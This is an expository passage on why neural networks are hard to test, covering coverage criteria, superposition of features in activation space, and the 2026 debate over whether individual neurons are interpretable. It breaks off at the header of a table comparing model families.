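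A path in an ordinary program can fail this way too. If the code takes 10% off a price when it should take off 1, a test with a price of 10 passes, but the result is wrong for nearly every other price. A reviewer can compare that line of code with the written price list, but the formula for one region of a digit classifier has 784 coefficients for each of the ten digits, and nobody has a specification to compare them with.

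### Smooth activation functions and finite inputs

Many networks do not divide their inputs into linear regions. ReLU has a corner at zero, which creates the boundary between on and off. Sigmoid, tanh and Swish are smooth curves, so a network that uses them has no natural boundaries. A tester can still impose some, for example by recording whether each sum is positive, but the output will not be linear within the resulting pieces. Most current language models use gated neurons, whose output is not linear within such pieces either.

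Even these networks have finitely many possible inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 levels of gray, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. These sets are too large for anyone to list, so nobody can run a network on every input in them.

Dividing the inputs into coarser classes does not necessarily help. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier criterion that cuts the input space into boxes and requires one test in each, and they compare it to path coverage. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range into a dark half and a light half produces 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, boxes.

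Ordinary programs can also have huge input spaces, so size alone does not distinguish networks from programs. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible inputs, yet programmers are content to test it with a few. They can see that the same short procedure handles every pair, so they have reason to expect that if the function works for those few, it will work for the rest.

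### Loops also create endless paths

Programs can have too many paths as well. Suppose the ticket program runs in a loop to price a whole group. It can take any of four paths for each visitor, so a group of ten has 4¹⁰ possible paths, or about a million. If the group can be any size, the number of paths is unlimited. Testers can still aim to cover the branches: two for age, two for the day, and two for whether the loop continues or stops.

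Covering those six branches is a useful first goal because they are few and correspond to cases people care about, such as children and weekends. The loop treats every visitor the same way, so it is reasonable to expect a program that prices single visitors correctly to price ten correctly. The goal is incomplete because tests can cover all six branches without including a child at the weekend.

A ReLU network has an equally small goal, which is to turn every neuron on at least once and off at least once. For 100 neurons, that makes 200 outcomes. This goal requires more than a single test but far less than covering every activation pattern. However, we lack a reason to think that each outcome corresponds to a case that matters. The effect of turning on a neuron also depends on its neighbors, because their combined activations determine which neurons in the next layer are on.

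A tester might instead merge regions that compute nearly the same thing into larger units. This might work, since *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding that many neighboring regions in trained networks have similar formulas. But the tester would have to decide how similar the formulas must be, and two inputs close to a decision boundary can get opposite answers even from the same formula.

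### Adversarial examples in small cells

Smaller classes would group inputs that produce nearly the same activations, which should therefore be more alike. The main difficulty with this approach is adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gets them wrong.

Small changes can have large effects even inside a single linear region. Suppose that in one such region, the difference between the scores for 4 and 9 has a coefficient of either 0.1 or −0.1 for each of the 784 pixels. If we change every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose each direction to favor 9, the difference shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.6. If we choose the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.06. A tester who adds random noise to a picture of a 4 could therefore see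 the network classify it correctly many times, even though the network misclassifies a deliberately altered picture in the same region.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe what they call a preliminary exploration of the cells that coverage criteria define. They found adversarial examples throughout this finely divided space, while the available natural inputs were very sparse. The natural inputs are sparse because there are so many cells. Dividing the range of each of 100 neurons into 1,000 sections creates up to 10³⁰⁰ cells, and 10,000 test images can reach at most 10,000 of them.

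This creates two problems for a tester. If a cell contains a natural image that the network reads correctly and an adversarial one that it misreads, a passing test gives little evidence about the rest of the cell. And if nearly every natural image falls into its own cell, each new test raises the count by one regardless of its content, so the count just measures the number of tests. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes the objection that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural inputs that the network misclassifies.

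Li and colleagues offer another explanation for earlier reports that tests with high coverage find many faults. The tools that produced those tests often searched for adversarial inputs at the same time. If such inputs are nearly everywhere, a search for them will find failures whether or not it also raises coverage. They consider this search a more likely cause of the reported successes than the coverage.

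The follow-up paper *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of classes as a statistical trade-off. Finer classes can make the inputs within each class more alike, but make it harder for a small sample to represent every class. In a program, branches and paths often give the tester a workable compromise. The researchers see no obvious structure in a network that offers a similar compromise, so they use the joint output of its last hidden layer instead.

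## How can a network hold more features than neurons?

Neurons and activation patterns don't give a tester a short list of cases that matter. Features look more promising because the network uses them, but a network can have many more features than neurons, since it can represent each feature as a direction in the space formed by all the neurons of a layer.

### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with d neurons form a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a point in a d-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space. A network represents a feature as a direction if strengthening the feature always moves the point the same way. With n features of strengths x₁, …, xₙ and directions w₁, …, wₙ, the activations are

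h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Take two neurons whose activations can be negative. Suppose "this text is in French" has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "this text is a question" has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A French question has both features at strength 1, so the activations are (0.2, 1.4). To read a feature, a later neuron takes the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

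- French: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1
- question: −0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1

A French statement has activations of (0.8, 0.6), and the same readouts give 1 and 0. Every neuron computes a weighted sum, so a later neuron can pick out a direction in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to represent features as directions.

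The two readouts do not affect each other because the directions are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero. A d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others, an effect called interference. A network can filter out much of the interference from a single active feature, so serious errors tend to arise when features with overlapping directions are active together.

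### The toy model

To find out when training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a model that squeezes n features into d dimensions and tries to read them back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, so the entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap between features i and j. The vector b contains one bias per feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature and summed over the training inputs:

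L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The inputs are artificial, so the researchers know the true features, which nobody does for an ordinary network. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

They varied the sparsity and importance of the features. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the trained models changed as follows:

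| Sparsity | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important features, in perpendicular directions |
| 80% | the four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | all five features, as a pentagon |

A version without the ReLU never shared dimensions. At every sparsity it kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest.

The change from dedicated to shared dimensions was abrupt. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, each feature took up half a dimension on average over a wide range of sparsity, which corresponds to about 60 features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Depending on their sparsity, features also formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) later proved that features in this model must form such regular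 arrangements when they use all the available capacity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Why sparsity makes sharing cheap

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), independently of the other. The features get opposite directions, 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. The model reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h):

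| x₁, x₂ | h | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (both wrong) |

The model makes errors only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², and its expected squared error is 2p². If it instead used the whole dimension for feature 1 and always read feature 2 as zero, the expected squared error would be p. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference.

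The ReLU is essential here because it turns the absent feature's negative readout into zero. Even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are. If directions have a small positive overlap, a negative bias can push their unwanted readouts below zero, so the ReLU removes them too.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of d small terms, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The probability that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), so large overlaps are very unlikely.

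N random directions in d dimensions form about N²/2 pairs. As long as N is below e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than one, so at least one choice of directions has no such pair. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, which allows angles between about 84° and 96°, at least about 28,000 directions fit. With 8,192 dimensions, at least about 780 million fit, because doubling the dimensions squares the bound.

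### Five features in two dimensions

A plane is so cramped that we can see the interference directly. Arrange five directions of length 1 as a pentagon, 72° apart. Neighbors such as 1 and 2 overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and all other pairs, such as 1 and 3, overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. Set every bias to −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbors. The readouts are:

| Features on, at strength 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
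|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is on alone, the model identifies it correctly but at reduced strength, because the bias also subtracts 0.309 from its readout. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models compensate with longer directions. In this example, making every direction about 1.2 times as long and changing the biases to −0.447 would restore the readout to 1.

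When features 1 and 3 are both on, the readout for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.309 from each, so its readout is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. The output therefore shows only feature 2, which is absent from the input. A better decoder could not fix this error, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times direction 2, which gives the same activations as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618.

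The model identifies all five features when a tester turns them on one at a time. Of the ten possible pairs, the five pairs of neighbors also work, and the other five fail like features 1 and 3. If each feature is on in 5% of inputs, independently and at full strength, only about 1% of inputs activate a failing pair and nothing else. The fault lies in the combination of features 1 and 3, since the model handles each correctly alone and in some other pairs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a similar point with a measure of interference that accounts for how often features occur together. Two features that are never active together have zero interference by this measure, however much their directions overlap.

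The ticket program also failed only on a combination, the child at the weekend. Its tester could guess that age and day might interact, because both change the price, but two features in superposition may be unrelated. Elhage and colleagues found that the features that interfered in their models tended to be ones that rarely occurred together. Ivanov and colleagues give marine biology and abstract algebra as two topics that could share dimensions for this reason. The combinations most likely to fail may therefore be ones that few testers would think to try.

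### Distributed, superposed or merely rotated

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated features is called polysemantic. Superposition produces such neurons, but so do other arrangements that affect testing quite differently.

Distributed representation is the broadest of these ideas. Chris Olah (2023), in an informal note, argues that it covers two strategies, composition and superposition, and illustrates them with colored shapes. With four colors and four shapes, a network could represent the sixteen possible objects in several ways:

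- A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object.
- A compositional code uses eight neurons, one for each color and one for each shape. A red square activates two of them.
- A dense code uses four neurons and gives each object its own on/off pattern, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers.

The compositional code represents each object with a pattern over several neurons, but each color and shape has its own neuron, so their directions don't overlap. The "red" neuron responds to both a red square and a red circle, so it would look polysemantic to someone searching for neurons that detect particular objects. The dense code uses superposition, which saves neurons but prevents it from representing arbitrary sets of objects at once. Olah argues that the two strategies compete, because d on/off neurons can store either d features that combine freely or exponentially many that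 never combine. Networks with sparse features can mix the two strategies.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. In the French question example, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are perpendicular and the readouts are perfect. Measuring activations along those two directions instead of along the neurons would give each feature its own axis. Changing axes can't do this for features in superposition, because there are more features than axes. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping feature directions from which some decoder can recover the features, regardless of how individual neurons respond.

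The hidden layer of the toy model has no activation function, so we can rotate all its directions together without changing WᵀW or the output. Applying an activation function to each neuron removes this freedom and favors solutions where features line up with neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, some neurons each represented a single feature. As sparsity increased, more neurons became polysemantic, and a single model could contain both kinds.

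Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists this cause along with rotation and the redundancy that noise in training can encourage. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

### How many features a layer can store

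In a large layer, many features are active at once, and their small overlaps can add up. The number k of active features therefore matters much more than the total number n. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied how many dimensions a layer needs if a fixed linear readout must recover every combination of up to k features. They proved that a number of dimensions on the order of

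k² log n

is enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(n/k) are necessary. A layer can thus store exponentially many features, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions it needs.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all k overlaps shift a readout in the same direction. Keeping each overlap below ε/k keeps their total below ε. Since random directions overlap by about 1/√d, d has to grow with k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, but an ordinary layer does not perform this search in one step. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout does not help much in the worst case.

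Typical inputs are easier, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random directions and any fixed set of k active features with strengths of at most 1. Without other noise, every readout is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For a million features with 20 active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 3,060 dimensions. With the random directions described above, it would take about 88,000 dimensions to guarantee the same accuracy for every set of 20 features by keeping each overlap below 0.5/20.

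*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for the toy model's own formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when features are either on or off and the model only has to identify which are on. With suitable directions, the model can identify on the order of d/log n active features when they are chosen at random, but only about √d in the worst case. A layer could therefore pass nearly every random test and still fail on some combinations of features.

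Someone searching for such combinations might find them, which suggests a link to adversarial examples. The toy model's vulnerability to small, deliberate changes to its input more than tripled as superposition formed. The link is less clear in larger networks. Bereska and colleagues found that training a network to resist such changes sometimes increased their estimate of how many features it represented, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts a decrease.

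### Why computing costs more than storing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. For example, it might compute the AND of features i and j, which is on only when both are on. It can add the two readouts and compare the sum with 1.5, since two active features give 2 and one gives 1. But the sum also contains the interference from both readouts, while the gap between one active feature and two is still only 1.

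Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions are needed when the feature directions and the sets of active features are random. With k of n features active and n = k⁴, reading back every feature reliably takes about 18k ln k dimensions, and computing every pairwise AND takes about 50k ln k, even with the best common threshold. For 100 active features out of 100 million, these leading-order formulas give about 8,300 and 23,000 dimensions. The ratio between the two dimension counts approaches 1 if n grows much faster than any power of k.

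These figures count only the dimensions of the stored vector, and each AND still has its own output neuron. Sharing those neurons has limits too. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered a network whose weights can be chosen to compute q given ANDs in any order. A layer needs only on the order of log q dimensions to store the results when few are active at once, but a network with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight needs at least on the order of √(q log q) neurons per layer to compute them.

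Adler and Shavit's lower bound holds because the weights must encode the order of the ANDs. A million ANDs have 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 1.2 million weights, or one layer with roughly 1,100 inputs and 1,100 outputs. They also constructed networks that come close to this bound. The bound applies to a design that must handle every order, so a network built for one particular task can be smaller.

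Shi and colleagues describe one such design, which computes the AND of every pair of features with shared neurons. Each ReLU neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it turns on when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of features i and j, the network averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active pairs also turn on some of these neurons, but they have little effect on the average if few features are active. Because each neuron contributes to many ANDs, a test that activates one shows only that some pair in its selection was active.

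### What remains unproved for trained networks

These theorems show what a network can do with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 hidden neurons that appeared to compute 100 separate functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the network's advantage disappeared when they removed a linear mixture of the features from the task. In a later experiment without the mixture, whether the toy network shared neurons among features depended on how training measured error. It handled only half the features when trained on squared error. Penalizing the fourth power of the error instead produced a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features.

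The theory also assumes that activations are sums of feature directions and that few features are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as f(x) = Az(x), where z(x) lists the feature strengths, most of which are zero, and the matrix A is "well-behaved" enough for the features to be recoverable. Many of the results rely on random directions to ensure that A is well-behaved. Li, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether their reliability results hold for directions a network has learned. Some concepts may not have a single direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as a circle, so the overlaps between the days' representations reflect their order.

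Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the toy model's standard inputs make them independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can strengthen the correct readout. Vompa suggests that the directions for "Christmas" and "December" may reinforce each other, but points out that a network must also handle "Christmas in July". If the network relies on December to help it recognize Christmas, it could do well on ordinary text but fail on that phrase.

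Applying any of these results to a particular network would require knowing its feature directions and how many features are active at once. Researchers can estimate both, for example with sparse autoencoders, but they have no list of the true features to check the estimates against.

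## Do neurons in trained networks stand for one thing each?

Most interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, used to think that a typical neuron was polysemantic, meaning it stood for several things, probably because of superposition. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, abandoned it in October 2026 and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. Two studies supported parts of the argument the following month. The newer results are partly due to better tools and larger models. They also reflect different choices about what to measure, so the old and new figures are hard to compare.

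### Cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it as an example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things, because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The standard interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that the neuron just happened to pick up both cats and cars, which have no underlying feature in common as far as anyone can tell.

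*Zoom In* also described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs in the next layer. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This was the original example of superposition in a trained network.

### Two counts from 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons from 0 to 14 on how much sense their activity made. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

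The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. It turned the activity of the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to describe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions one that represented God. After this success, much of the field studied learned features instead of neurons.

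The other count covered every neuron of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 307,200 of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, gave GPT-4 passages of text together with a neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation. They then asked GPT-4 to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%. (Predictions capture half the variance if their squared errors are half as large, on average, as those from always guessing the neuron's mean activation.)

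A neuron could fail this test even if it stands for only one thing. GPT-4 might miss the pattern, or describe it correctly and still predict the exact activations badly. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that one method could explain in 2023, and the share that stand for one thing could be much higher.

### The V shape

When Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate 4e:55, he saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell.

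These extra cases are important because people can find something in common between almost any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's approach with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, and turns out to detect products made in Italy. Such an explanation has to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs as well as fit the known ones. "V shape" does fairly well. It fits pool tables, which nobody would have guessed from "cats and cars", and it predicts that round things will not activate the neuron. It is less obvious how it accounts for cat legs.

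Cammarata has since qualified the claim. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. The neuron could still respond more strongly to a pointed cat than to other pointed objects.

He also rejects the earlier interpretation of the car and dog neurons. He writes that the network was not storing "car" in the pattern, because no later neuron recovers it from there, and that he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

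He offers another explanation for neurons that seem to mix things, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

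The two explanations imply different results for smaller networks. If superposition is the cause, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, whereas if Cammarata is right, its neurons should cover broader but still coherent categories. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller versions did cover broader, coherent categories. For example, small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

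In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% were. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main problem in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to deal with far more kinds of content than a classifier with 1,000 categories.

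### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of the model's gated neurons has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles produces a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons whose poles both do could be from 80% to 90%, depending on whether the remaining poles belong to the same neurons. Even then, a neuron may have two different jobs, one for each sign. Counting poles separately is reasonable because adding a vector and subtracting it have opposite effects on the next layers, but it is not the same as finding one job per neuron. Even a small percentage of poles is a large number.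 Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2% to 4% of its poles would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. With a sample of that size, chance would rarely shift the result by more than about four percentage points. This is the same model that gave 1.7% in 2023, so the increase must come from better tools and a different standard of success. A neuron can have one main meaning even if no short explanation predicts half the variance in its activations. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi makes the same complaint about the more widely quoted jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also compares different models.

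Better tools explain some of the apparent mixing. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings, which were in Base64 (a way of encoding data as text), and translated the Bengali. He found "pr" in both. A rater in 2023 could easily have missed the connection.

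Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Reasonable people can disagree about the "do it yourself" neuron, for example. It has one job if detecting a family of expressions that grew out of "iy" counts as a single job, but at least two if a person must be able to state the job without knowing how the neuron developed.

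Cammarata partly concedes the point in a note on the 90% figure. He writes that the figure depends on what one views as "one thing" and how one counts weak activations, and that he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. When only strong activations count, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, again from small samples.

### Strong and weak activations

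The treatment of weak activations can change the verdict on a neuron completely. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic, which also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose that its activations in a million tokens of text were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Topic of the text | Tokens | Activation on each | Share of active tokens | Share of total activation |
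|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 100 | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| Other voyages | 2,000 | 3 | 28% | 50% |
| Steam engines | 5,000 | 1 | 70% | 42% |

A rater who looks at the strongest activations will conclude that the neuron represents the Titanic, while one who samples active tokens at random will see mostly steam engines and may well conclude that the neuron has no clear function. To choose between these interpretations, we need to know how much the weak activations contribute to the model's behavior.

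In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts chosen by the router have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Removing more than nine in ten activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2 before the removal, that rise would add 0.058 and lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%.

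However, an average can hide a large rise in loss on a few tokens. If the whole rise fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 1/330 of its former probability. The neurons are also ranked separately for each token, so a neuron that makes no difference on one token may be among the 320 on the next. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a neuron has most of its influence when it is strongly active, but it does not identify a large group of neurons that the model could do without. Tigges and colleagues place a neuron's influence mainly above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd.

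They then asked whether a neuron's strong activations share a common purpose. They traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

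Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that their procedure could have repaired at best.
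- Text written from the description activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much harder to pass with a description that merely sounds plausible, because the description must predict new activations. But they could test rare jobs more strictly. Activating text is easy to tell apart from random text, and a description of the Colorado neuron that left out tornadoes could be right nearly every time. The simulation test covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* had used a more demanding test, in which explanations had to predict the size of activations in general.

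### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Most studies of polysemanticity look at the inputs that activate a neuron, but looking at what the neuron adds to the model's computation can give a different answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both prompts it pushes the model toward the word "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention the name.

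Neurons look simpler from the output side because their output weights are the same for every input. The input changes only the size and sign of a neuron's activation, so the neuron can only add some amount of the same vector to the residual stream or subtract it. The "John" neuron subtracts its vector, since its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

A single vector could still stand for several unrelated concepts. To see how often this happens, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contributed in particular cases, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers may not need a separate dictionary for each layer.

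The result is compatible with a neuron that responds to many unrelated inputs. *NeuronScope* (2026) studies the inputs and starts from the observation that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. It uses a group of AI agents to split each neuron's activity into parts and describe them separately. In three open language models, these descriptions matched the neurons' activations better than those from existing methods that write one explanation in a single pass. Longer descriptions revised over several rounds might match better anyway, so this does not prove that the parts are unrelated. But it suggests that one short phrase often leaves out part of what a neuron responds to.

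Whether to look at the neuron's input or its output depends on the purpose. The output can be used to explain why the model wrote "John", but someone who knows only that the neuron is active cannot tell whether the text is about passwords or the Gospels.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

Even if every neuron had one job, a model might use too many of them at once for researchers to study individually. Researchers preferred learned features partly because a few of them seemed to explain a behavior that would otherwise involve a great many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this advantage came mostly from how earlier studies had compared the two.

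They tested how Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons that mattered most and 40 other pairs to test them. They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair by the effect of a small change in that activation on the model's preference. Then they kept the top-ranked neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They scored the result as

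faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

where m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured with only the circuit's neurons intact, with none intact, and with all of them intact. If the preference were 0 with none, 4 in the full model and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged out only the circuit's neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

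About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, roughly as few as with features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favored such learned features partly because they used the entries of a layer's output vector as "neurons", although each entry is a sum of contributions from every neuron in the layer. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating importance closed the rest of the gap.

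All the test sentences call for a verb, and the averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only need to supply the difference between singular and plural. They may also serve other functions in other sentences. In a second task, Arora and colleagues looked at questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

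Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the removal test from Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons they had to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high. The other families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed smaller increases:

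| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
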